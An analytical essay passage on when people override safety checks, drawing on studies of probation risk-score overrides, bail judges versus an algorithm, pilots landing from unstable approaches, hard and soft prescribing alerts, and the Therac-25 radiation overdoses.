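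The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), shows where accuracy was lost. It followed 259,571 people under US federal supervision and counted arrests in the two years after each person's first assessment. Officers had overridden the assessed risk level of 27,480 of them (10.6%). Some overrides followed a policy for a whole category of people, such as those convicted of sex offences. Others were discretionary, with the officer judging the individual and having to justify the decision.

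| Type of override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of adjusted levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-offence policy | 12,321 | .66 | .51 |
| Other policy | 1,931 | .63 | .60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | .67 | .63 |
| All | 27,480 | .67 | .56 |

The steep fall in the bottom row comes mostly from the sex-offence policy, under which officers put 93% of the people concerned at the highest level. With so little variation in level, the AUC was bound to be close to .5, whatever the officers knew. This does not prove the policy wrong, because the AUC treats every arrest alike, and an officer may want to watch someone closely when a new offence would be grave, even if it is unlikely.

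The discretionary overrides are the better test of judgement, and they did less damage, but they narrowed the differences in rearrest rates between levels. On the original scale, police rearrested 7.4% of these people at the lowest level, 20.6% at the second and 29.3% at the third. After the officers moved them, the rates were 7.6% at the second level, 18.1% at the third and 21.7% at the fourth.

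The reasons officers gave look more like factors the tool already scores than unusual facts it misses. The most common was a substance abuse problem, which appeared in 25.1% of the discretionary overrides whose reasons the researchers could code. Criminal history appeared in 9.6%. The tool scores both, so an officer who raises someone's level because of drug use is counting the drug use twice.

An earlier study that Cohen and colleagues describe comes closer to measuring how informative the officers' worry was. It covered 58,524 federal assessments from 2012 and 2013. People whose level an officer had changed were rearrested at about the same rate as people with the same original level whose level had not been changed. An officer's wish to change the level therefore added almost no information beyond the original score, whereas dermatologists' doubts about a skin patch were far more informative.

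The comparison may be unfair to the officers, however, because overrides were not assigned at random and an override changes what happens next. An officer who correctly senses danger and then supervises the person closely may prevent the arrest that would have confirmed the officer's judgment. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because 15.0% of the overridden people were rearrested whether they are sorted by original or adjusted level. That match doesn't rule out the explanation, because both totals count the same 27,480 people and would be equal however well the supervision worked.

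The stronger evidence against overrides is that they improved prediction in none of the six earlier studies that Cohen and colleagues summarise. In one, by Guay and Parent, Canadian assessors lowered the risk level in 144 cases and raised it in 93, and accuracy among the overridden cases still fell. In another, of 11,008 young people in Ohio, the fall was too small to be statistically significant. Requiring a supervisor to approve each federal override did not solve the problem.

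### Judges and the bail algorithm

A bail judge decides whether someone charged with a crime goes home or stays in jail until the trial. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so its records allow a sharper test than the probation files.

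Before each decision, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant would miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The report recommended detaining the defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and releasing the rest. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention. Overall, they overrode 18% of the recommendations.

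A judge might override the algorithm because it has misjudged a defendant, or because the judge wants to release more people than its designers did. The second reason is a difference in values, not skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore held the release rate fixed. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared the result with what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests among those released, then reflects only who was released.

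This comparison is missing an outcome for people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge detained, because nobody can observe whether they would have skipped court. Leaving them out would bias the result, since judges presumably detained the people who worried them most.

The near-random assignment helps fill the gap. Judges who worked similar shifts saw similar mixes of defendants, so differences in their results come from their decisions. In an invented example, judges who release 80% of the defendants scoring below some cut-off see misconduct in 14% of those released, while judges who release 90% see it in 15%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 16%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off had been released. The researchers repeated the procedure at many cut-offs to build a comparison for every judge.

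The result depends on that extended line. Without it, assuming only that the detained defendants would all have behaved well or all badly, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%. The extrapolation is more credible than this range suggests, because many judges released nearly everyone below most cut-offs, so the line did not have to be extended far. Different ways of drawing it also gave similar answers.

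On these estimates, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at their own release rates. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. With 83% of defendants released, that is about 750 extra cases of missed court dates or new arrests in under three and a half years.

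The other 10% of judges, about six people, did better than the algorithm, which shows that discretion can add something. They overrode about as often as their colleagues, at similar points on the risk scale, and for defendants who looked similar on every factor in the algorithm. This doesn't quite fit Meehl's broken-leg exception, which is rare. Dawes, Faust and Meehl hoped that experts would gain by overriding sparingly.

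The difference appears to be private information and the skill to use it. The researchers built a second algorithm that predicted each group's release decisions from the factors the original algorithm used. The better judges made better decisions than the ones it predicted for them, which suggests that they were drawing on something useful outside those factors. The other judges made worse decisions than the ones it predicted for them, so whatever they added was noise. In a survey, the better judges put much more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic facts such as race.

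The weaker judges in the court data gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They gave too little weight to the aggravating factors that pretrial officers had marked on the report, such as a threat to a victim, which predicted a good deal and could have justified an override. After hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, these judges became more likely to detain people with low scores, but misconduct did not detectably change.

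Letting only the six good judges override the recommendation would require identifying them reliably. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, but the researchers still found the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to do this. The 90% and 10% are estimates for the group, after a correction for chance. Neither years of experience nor political affiliation distinguished the two kinds of judge. The one notable difference in background was that the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

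The judges might also have had aims that the study did not measure, although the law in this city allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent arrests, or looked separately at defendants of different races, ages and charges. A more important limit on applying the finding elsewhere is that the judges had little information. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked questions there. An engineer standing next to a machine can learn far more, so evidence from a court like this one probably understates what private information can contribute.

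### Landing when the rule says to go around

Risk scores and bail recommendations predict outcomes over the coming months. Someone who overrides one is disputing a forecast that is often wrong about the individual. A safety stop, by contrast, concerns a hazard that is present or close, and the person it stops may be able to remove the hazard by continuing. Airline pilots face this kind of check at the end of every flight.

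A landing approach is stable if the aircraft is on the right path at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps set, suitable engine thrust and a moderate rate of descent. Airlines commonly require all this by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud and by 500 feet in clear weather. If the approach is not stable by then, the crew is supposed to go around, which means they break off the landing, climb away and try again. The rule sets a strict standard of evidence, because the crew can read most of the conditions from the instruments. But nothing in the aircraft enforces the rule, so in practice the crew can override it.

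Flight crews nearly always override the rule that they should go around (abandon the landing and climb away) when an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the final report of a study for the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, puts unstable approaches at 3.5% to 4% of all approaches. Only about 3% of those ended in a go-around.

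The few newer figures are similar. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022) matched flight recordings with pilots' and controllers' reports from US operators for 2015 to 2018, and also found 3% compliance. In August 2026 Britain's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), warned in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026) that the number of unstable approaches continued to a landing was rising, but gave no rate. A trade-press commentary on the warning, AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), put compliance at 3% to 5%, a range the industry was already quoting in 2018.

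Pilots take into account how bad an approach is. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team found that crews went around from 16% of egregious unstable approaches, about five times the overall rate. This is better evidence that people distinguish between cases than the probation officers gave, but crews still landed from 84% of the worst approaches.

### Were the pilots wrong?

Many pilots would reply that the rule is at fault. Blajev and Curtis had survey responses from 2,340 pilots, and a main finding was that pilots did not see the criteria as realistic. The survey asked at what height various faults would make them go around. For an approach 20 to 25 knots too fast, the answer was a little over 300 feet, well below the usual check at 500 feet, according to slides from the firm that ran the research (Smith, 2018, *Go Around Decision-Making & Execution Project*). For wheels or flaps not yet set,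 it was above 500 feet. So pilots accepted some limits, but they thought some faults could still be corrected below the height at which the rule required a go-around.

The project's leaders partly agreed. William Curtis, an airline captain who co-chaired it, told a Flight Safety Foundation summit in 2014 that they did not want crews to go around from every unstable approach and the old criteria had become unrealistic and unmanageable. The 2017 report adds that parts of the foundation's guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches with very little risk.

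The CAA acknowledges that most of these landings also end well. FOCA, the Swiss aviation regulator, recorded no accidents or serious incidents from the unstabilised approaches reported in 2024, though crews corrected a third of them rather late. But the CAA calculates from British data for 2024 and 2025 that an approach continued while unstable is 80 to 100 times more likely to lead to an adverse event, usually a hard or long landing or a tail strike.

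Landing from an unstable approach can be much riskier than an ordinary landing and still usually end without incident. If one ordinary landing in 10,000 led to an adverse event, about one unstable landing in 100 would. The other 99 would seem to show that their crews were right to land, as uneventful overrides tend to. The CAA calls the practice "insidious" for this reason.

The size of the extra accident risk is much less certain. The CAA cites older Flight Safety Foundation data in which unstable approaches were a factor in 66% of approach and landing accidents. *Examining Unstable Approaches Risk Mitigating Efforts*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives 26% for 2016 to 2020. If 4% of approaches are unstable, an accident is about 47 times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one by the first figure, and about 8 times as likely by the second, which is still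 a good reason to want a rule.

But a crew at 500 feet can no longer choose a stable approach. Their choice is between landing from where they are and going around, which has its own dangers. Flight crews told the foundation's researchers that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's limits. The report also found a higher risk of losing control of the aircraft in a go-around than in any other phase of flight.

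By a rough calculation, unstable landings and go-arounds could go wrong about equally often. If unstable landings produce adverse events at 80 to 100 times the ordinary rate, they match the one-in-ten rate for go-arounds only if the ordinary rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 800. If ordinary landings are safer than that, go-arounds lead to trouble more often than the landings they replace. The two rates count events of different severity, since flying slightly too fast with the flaps out is not as bad as striking the tail on the runway. Even so, the 3% figure alone is not enough to conclude that the other 97% of crews chose badly.

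Directly comparing the outcomes of landings and go-arounds would not settle the question either, because crews choose which approaches to abandon. If they abandon the worst ones, as the 16% figure suggests, go-arounds will start from more difficult situations, and landings will look safer than they would have been from the abandoned approaches. Bail courts can reduce this kind of bias by assigning defendants to judges in rotation, but airlines will not assign go-arounds at random.

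The survey randomly assigned pilots who had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing to recall one or the other. This stopped them from choosing the more flattering story, though their memories could still be inaccurate. Pilots recalling a landing had communicated less during the approach and scored lower on all the survey's measures of awareness. Those recalling a go-around were more than four times as likely to report that somebody on the flight deck had prompted one. Some of the crews who landed may therefore never have made a considered decision to override, but carried on because nobody spoke up, much as doctors click past drug warnings.

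Of the 128 airline managers in the survey, 55% did not know their own airline's rate of compliance. Only 164 of the 880 managers who visited the survey site completed the survey, so the sample probably leaves out the least interested managers.

### Changing the rule instead of the pilots

Some airlines responded by changing the rule to one pilots could believe in. Air Canada kept 500 feet as the height by which an approach should be stable, but no longer required crews to abandon an unstable approach until 200 feet. *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, the airline's slides on the results, reports that landings from unstable approaches fell by 74%.

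Part of that fall is a matter of definition, because an approach that stabilizes between 500 and 200 feet no longer breaks the rule. The airline's new limit for touching down too far along the runway has a similar effect. Between 2021 and 2023, 153 landings touched down beyond 3,000 feet, but only 2 went beyond the new limit, which can be as far as 4,000 feet. The airline describes this as a 99% reduction in exposure to go-arounds, though it required no change in how aircraft landed.

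Other measures suggest that the flying also improved. The rate of approaches well above the proper path fell from 1.65 to 0.37, and the rate of high-speed landings fell from 1.58 to 0.31. Neither measure depends on where the airline sets its limit. However, the changes took effect as the pandemic began, and the slides include no comparison with an airline that kept the old rule, so the new procedure may not account for all of the improvement.

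Porter Airlines, also Canadian, changed what pilots say. *Reporting and Analyzing Data Equals Positive Safety Outcomes*, by Gronlund, Porter's director of flight operations, describes the old procedure. The pilot monitoring the instruments checked stability silently at 500 feet and had only one possible callout, "go around". A pilot who thought the approach could still be fixed had a reason to say nothing. Now the monitoring pilot must either call "stable" or name the fault at both 500 and 100 feet. Go-arounds rose from 0.75 to 1.73 per 1,000 flights. Gronlund takes the pattern as a sign that the procedure works and that crews make fewer unnecessary go-arounds. The rate alone is not enough to tell which of the added go-arounds were necessary.

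The CAA has instead tried to define the exception. Under its notice, the captain may still land from an unstable approach, but the decision should rest on "a specific, identifiable hazard" that makes going around the greater risk on that occasion. A fault in the aircraft or another aircraft outside its normal flight path would qualify. Schedule pressure, unease about the go-around and low confidence in flying it would not, and busy airspace should not normally count on its own.

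This exception is close to Meehl's broken-leg case because it depends on a fact that the rule does not take into account. Investigators can look for that fact afterwards in the flight data and the crew's report. During the approach, though, with a few hundred feet left to descend, the captain decides whether the hazard is there and does not need anyone else to agree.

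## Stops that the operator cannot waive alone

The best evidence on how firm a stop needs to be comes from prescribing, because hospitals can randomly assign which prescribers may override a rule. Their software can show one doctor a warning and block another's order, and researchers can compare what the two do next. Airlines will not randomize crews in this way.

### Warnings that doctors can dismiss

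Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record and warns of problems such as an allergy, a dose too high for weak kidneys, or two drugs that interact badly. Most of these warnings are soft stops, which the prescriber can override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covers 23 studies of how prescribers responded. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. All five studies that tracked harmful drug effects linked inappropriate overrides to more of them.

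An override is not a mistake if the warning was a false stop. To find out how often overrides were appropriate, pharmacists or physicians reviewed the patients' charts. They approved from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides, and the rate varied greatly with the kind of warning. The review includes these figures from Nanji and colleagues, who studied outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. The last column is calculated from the other two.

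| Warning about | Overrides per 100 warnings | Share of overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77 | 92% | 6 |
| Duplicate drug | 29 | 82% | 5 |
| Drug interaction | 60 | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78 | 12% | 69 |

The doctors dismissed allergy warnings and kidney warnings about equally often, although they were usually right to dismiss the allergy warnings and usually wrong to dismiss the kidney warnings. For every 100 allergy warnings, a hard stop would have blocked about 71 acceptable orders and 6 bad ones. For every 100 kidney warnings, it would have blocked about 9 acceptable orders and 69 bad ones. If a hospital makes all its warnings equally firm, some will therefore be too strict and others too lax.

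The figures do not transfer easily between hospitals. In an intensive care unit covered by the same review, reviewers approved 87.5% of the overrides of kidney warnings, against 12% in the outpatient study. The gap may partly reflect differences in the patients and partly the reviewers' judgments, since the criteria varied by study. Reviewers also assessed only the orders that doctors insisted on, not the ones they gave up, so the studies cannot supply the likelihood ratio needed to decide whether discretion is worthwhile.

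AHRQ's *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a rapid review by the US government's agency for healthcare research, covers publications up to April 2023. It again found that override rates were high but varied between studies, and that whether an override was appropriate depended largely on the type of warning. There was moderately strong evidence that decision support software reduces medication errors, but only weak evidence that it prevents injuries.

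Doctors may pay more attention to a warning based on the patient's own test result. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* describes warnings at Sanford Health, an American hospital group, that appear only when a genetic test has shown that the patient breaks down certain painkillers slowly. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%, below the range in the 2020 review. But the warnings also removed the unsuitable drug by default and offered a suitable alternative, so this convenience may have mattered as much as the evidence.

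### Two trials of warfarin warnings

In 2010 Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues published two randomised trials about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding. Taking certain other drugs with it raises that risk.

The first trial tested whether it helps to require clinicians to respond to a warning. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two warnings against combining warfarin with an NSAID (a painkiller such as ibuprofen). The control group saw a commercial alert that needed no response. The other group had to respond and, according to the trial's registration (reproduced in Syfrah, 2009), give a "reason for override".

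Requiring clinicians to respond to an alert before continuing did not make them more likely to abandon the order. They abandoned it after 25% of the alerts that required a response and 28% of the passive alerts. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and even at the most favourable end of the confidence interval, requiring a response would raise the rate only from 28% to about 35%.

The second trial, which involved 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, used a much firmer stop. It concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in people who take warfarin. HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations* describes how the software blocked the order when a clinician in the intervention group tried to combine the two drugs. To proceed, the clinician had to either telephone the pharmacist or enter one particular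 reason, the prevention of a type of pneumonia that the antibiotic is often needed for. The researchers called this a "nearly hard" stop because the clinician could enter that reason without anyone else's consent. In the control group, pharmacists telephoned prescribers who had ordered both drugs, which was the hospitals' usual practice.

Clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group and 13.5% of the 148 in the control group. The trial counted an order as given up if the clinician did not re-enter it within ten minutes. This may slightly overstate the stop's effect, because a pharmacist's call could have changed a prescriber's mind after the ten minutes, but the gap of nearly 44 percentage points is far too large for this to explain.

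The researchers nevertheless stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the hospitals' ethics board had at first objected to the study because it thought the block so obviously effective that it would be unethical to leave the control patients without it.

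Accounts differ on whether the four patients came to harm. Penn Medicine reported that none did, and *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) also describes the consequences as not detrimental. But Strom told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm", and Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that it "actually hurt people". The trial's own summary describes clinically important delays. The sources may define harm differently, since a patient can go without an urgent drug for a time and recover fully. None of them describes a lasting injury.

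If the intervention group had dropped orders at the control group's rate, it would have dropped about 26 of the 194. It dropped 111, so by this rough estimate the stop prevented about 85 more combinations, with four known delays, or one for every 21 combinations prevented. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of the 85 combinations would have led to bleeding, which the trial did not measure. The ten-minute measure cannot answer this either, because it would have counted a doctor dropping an order the patient needed as a success.

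The difference between the two trials should not be attributed entirely to firmness. Strom described the antibiotic interaction as one of very few "that have been shown to matter", so the doctors may have taken that warning more seriously however firm it was. But most of the control group in that trial went ahead with the order, which suggests that the seriousness of the interaction alone would not have stopped them. After the trial, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist telephone the prescriber. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients.

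### Three levels in one hospital

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged during 2024 at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. The software had three levels of warning. At the lowest, the doctor could ignore the message. At the middle level, the doctor had to revise the prescription or write a reason for keeping it. At the highest, the software would not issue the prescription until the doctor revised it. The hospital ended up not issuing 0.99% of the prescriptions flagged at the lowest level, 54.2% at the middle level and 96.91% at the highest.

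Those numbers suggest that doctors back down much more often when a stop is firmer, but prescriptions were not randomly assigned to levels. The levels covered different mistakes, and some mistakes are easier to admit than others. Doctors backed down on 67.8% of the flags about dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those about whether the drug suited the diagnosis. Dosing of one nasal spray, whose rule for children pharmacists revised in April, accounts for 15,113 (37%) of the 40,877 prescriptions the hospital did not issue. A different mix of rules could have produced very different percentages.

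The middle level also involved a pharmacist, but doctors could proceed without the pharmacist's consent. If a pharmacist was online, the doctor's written reason went to them for approval. The software issued the prescription if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds, which happened in 295 of the 1,384 cases sent to a pharmacist. If the pharmacist refused, the doctor could override the refusal by writing another reason. Doctors did this 60 times, and the software issued 58 of those prescriptions. Doctors accepted the other 160 of the 220 refusals, so pharmacists had some influence, but the check was still a soft stop because the doctor made the final decision.

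### What the reviews add

Hard stops usually work better than soft ones where researchers have compared them, but few studies have done so. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) found 32 relevant articles, only four of which compared the two. Hard stops did better in three of the four, according to Bresnick's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*. The fourth study examined reminders to renew orders for restraining patients. Both kinds of stop worked better than none, and the researchers found no difference between them.

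None of the four compared how often patients were harmed under the two kinds of stop. Among the studies of hard stops in general, 11 of the 15 that looked at the delivery of care found an improvement, but only half of those that looked at patients' health did. The evidence that hard stops change what doctors do is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they help patients. The reviewers also found that users resented and worked around some hard stops, which is another reason not to assume that blocking an order prevents an injury.

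The wider literature on alerts has a similar weakness. Bell and colleagues found that 84.1% of the 69 studies they reviewed reported better prescribing, but only 8 of the 13 randomised trials did, compared with 50 of the 56 studies with weaker designs. Most of the studies compared prescribing before and after a hospital introduced an alert, so other changes in the meantime could have affected the results.

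How far this applies outside medicine depends on how much harm a delay does. Four delays were enough to end the Philadelphia trial because a patient who needs a drug may get worse without it. When a factory press will not start, the factory loses only output, so an engineer can accept many more false stops than a hospital can. The finding that people continue past a prompt they can satisfy by themselves probably applies more widely, because it does not depend on anything specific to drugs.

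### A reason in writing

Requiring a written reason is meant to make a soft stop harder to override. Strom's first trial suggests that the requirement has no effect, but the best-known trial of it found a clear one.

Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, studied 248 clinicians in 47 American practices. They counted antibiotic prescriptions for colds and similar infections, which antibiotics do not help. In some of the practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for such a patient had to respond to a prompt for a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician left the response blank, the record showed that no justification was given. The clinician could avoid having either entry in the record by cancelling the order.

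Over 18 months, the rate of inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. The decline without the prompt was thus more than half as large as the decline with it. All the clinicians had completed a course on the prescribing guidelines beforehand and knew that researchers were counting their prescriptions, and either of these could have made the control group more careful. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a later review, reports that the prompt reduced the rate by an adjusted 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 9.1).

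In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the rate dropped from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, almost exactly as it did with the prompt in the main trial. The researchers found no significant link between the drop and any of the measures they were testing, though the pilot was small and could have missed a real effect of a few points. A hospital that introduced such a prompt without a comparison group and saw this drop would probably have given the prompt all the credit.

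Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) followed the practices for a year after switching off the prompt and found that its effect did not last. Inappropriate prescribing rose from about 6% to about 10% in the practices that had used the prompt, while it continued to fall in the control practices, from about 14% to about 12%. By the end of that year, there was no reliable difference between the two groups.

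The prompt may have worked while it was in place for three reasons. Having to justify a prescription may have made doctors look harder at whether the patient needed it. Doctors may also have cancelled orders because that was quicker than typing an explanation, or because colleagues might read a weak excuse in the patient's record.

Evidence seems the least likely of the three explanations. The prompt displayed guidance, but it did not require a test result, and clinicians could type whatever they liked. The trial's protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, assumes that doctors who overprescribe may already know the guidelines, so more information would change little. The rebound is consistent with that assumption. If the prompt had taught clinicians something about their patients' infections, they should have remembered at least part of it after the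 prompt disappeared.

The rebound doesn't show whether the extra effort or being seen had changed prescribing, because both ended on the same day. In another part of the trial, some practices received regular emails comparing their clinicians' rates of inappropriate prescribing with those of the best performers. The emails added no work to writing a prescription, but they reduced inappropriate prescribing by about 5 points relative to the control practices, and some of that reduction remained a year after the emails stopped. So knowing that someone is counting can be enough to change how clinicians prescribe. *Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a 2026 review of trials in children, likewise found the most consistent effects where clinicians had to account for their prescribing or received feedback on it.

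Strom's warfarin trial supports the same conclusion, though less directly. That alert also required a reason and had no effect, so having to give one is not enough by itself. The two trials differed in too many ways to prove that visibility made the difference, and the greater effort of writing a long explanation may also have mattered. A direct test would need a group of clinicians who had to type a reason that nobody would read, which Meeker and colleagues' trial did not have.

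The reasons people give for overrides when they expect no one to read them suggest what would happen if operators could waive these stops alone. The American health service for veterans required prescribers to give a reason before overriding a critical drug interaction warning, yet 53% of the responses were "no reason provided". In the 2020 review of overrides, one of the two most common reasons was "will monitor". *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* concerns a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times, and in 650 of those cases (88%) they chose a promise to repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient.

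A clinician's promise to repeat a measurement after a warning is even weaker evidence than a tick against something reported as done. The promise may well be sincere, and repeating the measurement is a sensible way to handle the warning. But the software accepts the promise as soon as the clinician selects it, and the clinician then moves on to the next patient. A hospital could make the promise more useful by having the software check for the measurement a week later.

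### The machine that let its operators proceed

All of these stops come before the drug reaches the patient. A stop that comes after the harm has begun may be too late, however firm it is, as happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with a beam of electrons or X-rays. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) traced six massive overdoses that the machine gave to patients in the United States and Canada between June 1985 and January 1987.

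*The Operator Interface*, a companion piece, describes two ways the machine could shut down. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", used for supposedly less serious faults, the operator only had to press the P key, for "proceed". The operator could do this up to five times before the machine required a reset.

Operators had little basis for deciding whether to press it. Some error messages were just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. The pauses were also very common. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified to having become insensitive to the messages and having learned in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible.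 Hundreds of harmless pauses would have seemed to confirm this.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had also weakened a better check before it installed the first machine. Operators positioned the patient and set the machine by hand in the treatment room, then typed the settings again at a console outside. The computer allowed treatment only if the two sets matched. Operators complained that this took too long, so AECL let them copy the settings from the treatment room by pressing the return key. After that, the screen could display "verified" when the operator had entered the settings only once.

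On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons, noticed the slip and corrected it. The correction came too fast for part of the software to detect, so that part continued setting up the beam for X-rays. Another part moved the machine's turntable to the position for electrons, and no check compared the beam setup with the turntable position. The operator pressed return several times to accept the other settings, saw that the machine was ready and turned on the beam.

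The machine paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading of 6 units of radiation out of the 202 the operator had requested. The reading was low because the dose had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. Later simulations suggested that the patient received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180. The operator believed the patient had received too little and pressed P to resume treatment. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose came. The operator could not see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. The patient died five months later.

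The P key made this accident worse, but the first dose had already done terrible damage before there was any stop to override. When the same fault occurred at the same centre on 11 April, the operator ran into the room instead of pressing P. That patient died three weeks later, even though the machine had fired only once. If AECL had removed the key, the first patient would have been spared the second dose, but it would not have helped the patient on 11 April. Leveson and Turner called the interface "really a side issue in the accidents".

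The centre had taken the machine out of service between the two accidents. Engineers from AECL spent a day trying to reproduce the error and failed, and one of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. An independent firm then found no sign of the electrical fault that AECL had suggested as the cause. The centre started treating patients again on 7 April. It had accepted a failure to find the fault as evidence that there was none, although nobody had overridden a warning in the ordinary sense. After the second accident, the centre's physicist and the operator reproduced the error by editing the prescription as quickly as an experienced operator would, which the engineers had not done.

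An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error, but the error injured no one because protective circuits, which worked independently of the computer, kept the beam from turning on when the settings were unsafe. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, sometimes three times a week. New students made unusual mistakes at the keyboard. After the Tyler accidents, Borger worked out that certain sequences of edits triggered the error, and that the circuits had kept a potentially lethal error from doing more than tripping fuses and breakers.

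The same protection had hidden the error for years. Because nobody got hurt, nobody had a pressing reason to find out why the fuses kept blowing. AECL reused software from the older machines in the Therac-25 but chose not to duplicate all the hardware protection that had made that software safe. An interlock that works well can make the system it guards look more reliable than it is. Before anyone could safely decide to do without the protection, the clinics and the manufacturer would have needed to treat each blown fuse as a sign of a fault and ask what the fuse had prevented.

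Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL for changes in November 1985, more than four months before the first Tyler accident. According to a timeline from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the regulator wanted additional hardware interlocks and wanted any malfunction to end the treatment, with no option to continue by pressing a single key. Ending the treatment would have made the stop harder to override, but the interlocks were more important because a suitable one could have kept the beam from firing at all.

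The final repairs to the Therac-25 in 1987 corrected the software and added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and cuts off the beam after one pulse, as well as a device that monitors the position of the turntable. The FDA had concluded that software alone could not guarantee safe operation, and Leveson and Turner concluded that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. Thirty years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. A software fault can therefore disable a backup even if the operator cannot waive it.

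## What makes evidence count in a check

Requiring evidence does little good if a faulty machine could produce the same evidence as a safe one. The cancer centre at Tyler asked for evidence before it put the Therac-25 back into use, but the engineers' day of tests never included the fast editing that set off the fault, so the tests could not have revealed it.

To count as evidence, a check's result should probably differ when the hazard is present. The likelihood ratio measures this difference for a reassuring result as well as for an operator's confidence. A reassuring result that is 20 times as likely without the hazard as with it has a ratio of 20 and cuts the odds of a hazard to a twentieth. The day of tests at Tyler had a ratio of about 1, so the centre's staff should have been about as worried afterwards as before.

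The result must also come from something other than the belief being tested. The Therac-25's "verified" message stopped meeting this condition once operators could copy in the settings it was supposed to check.

Evidence applies only to the case and moment in which it was gathered. The live-music app's tests examined a page while it was still loading, so their results were not evidence about the same page a few seconds later.

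The result of a check counts as evidence only if a person or a system reads it. The Therac-20's blown fuses were strong evidence of a fault, but nobody treated them as evidence until patients had died on the newer Therac-25.

Work has to stop when the required evidence is missing. In *Retained surgical sponges*, Steelman, Shaw and colleagues (2018) reviewed 319 reports of sponges left inside patients, most of them in American hospitals. In one operation, an electronic detector sounded because a sponge was still in the patient, but the staff had counted the sponges and found none missing, and they ignored the alarm.

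A check can satisfy four of these conditions and still let a hazard through because it fails the other one.

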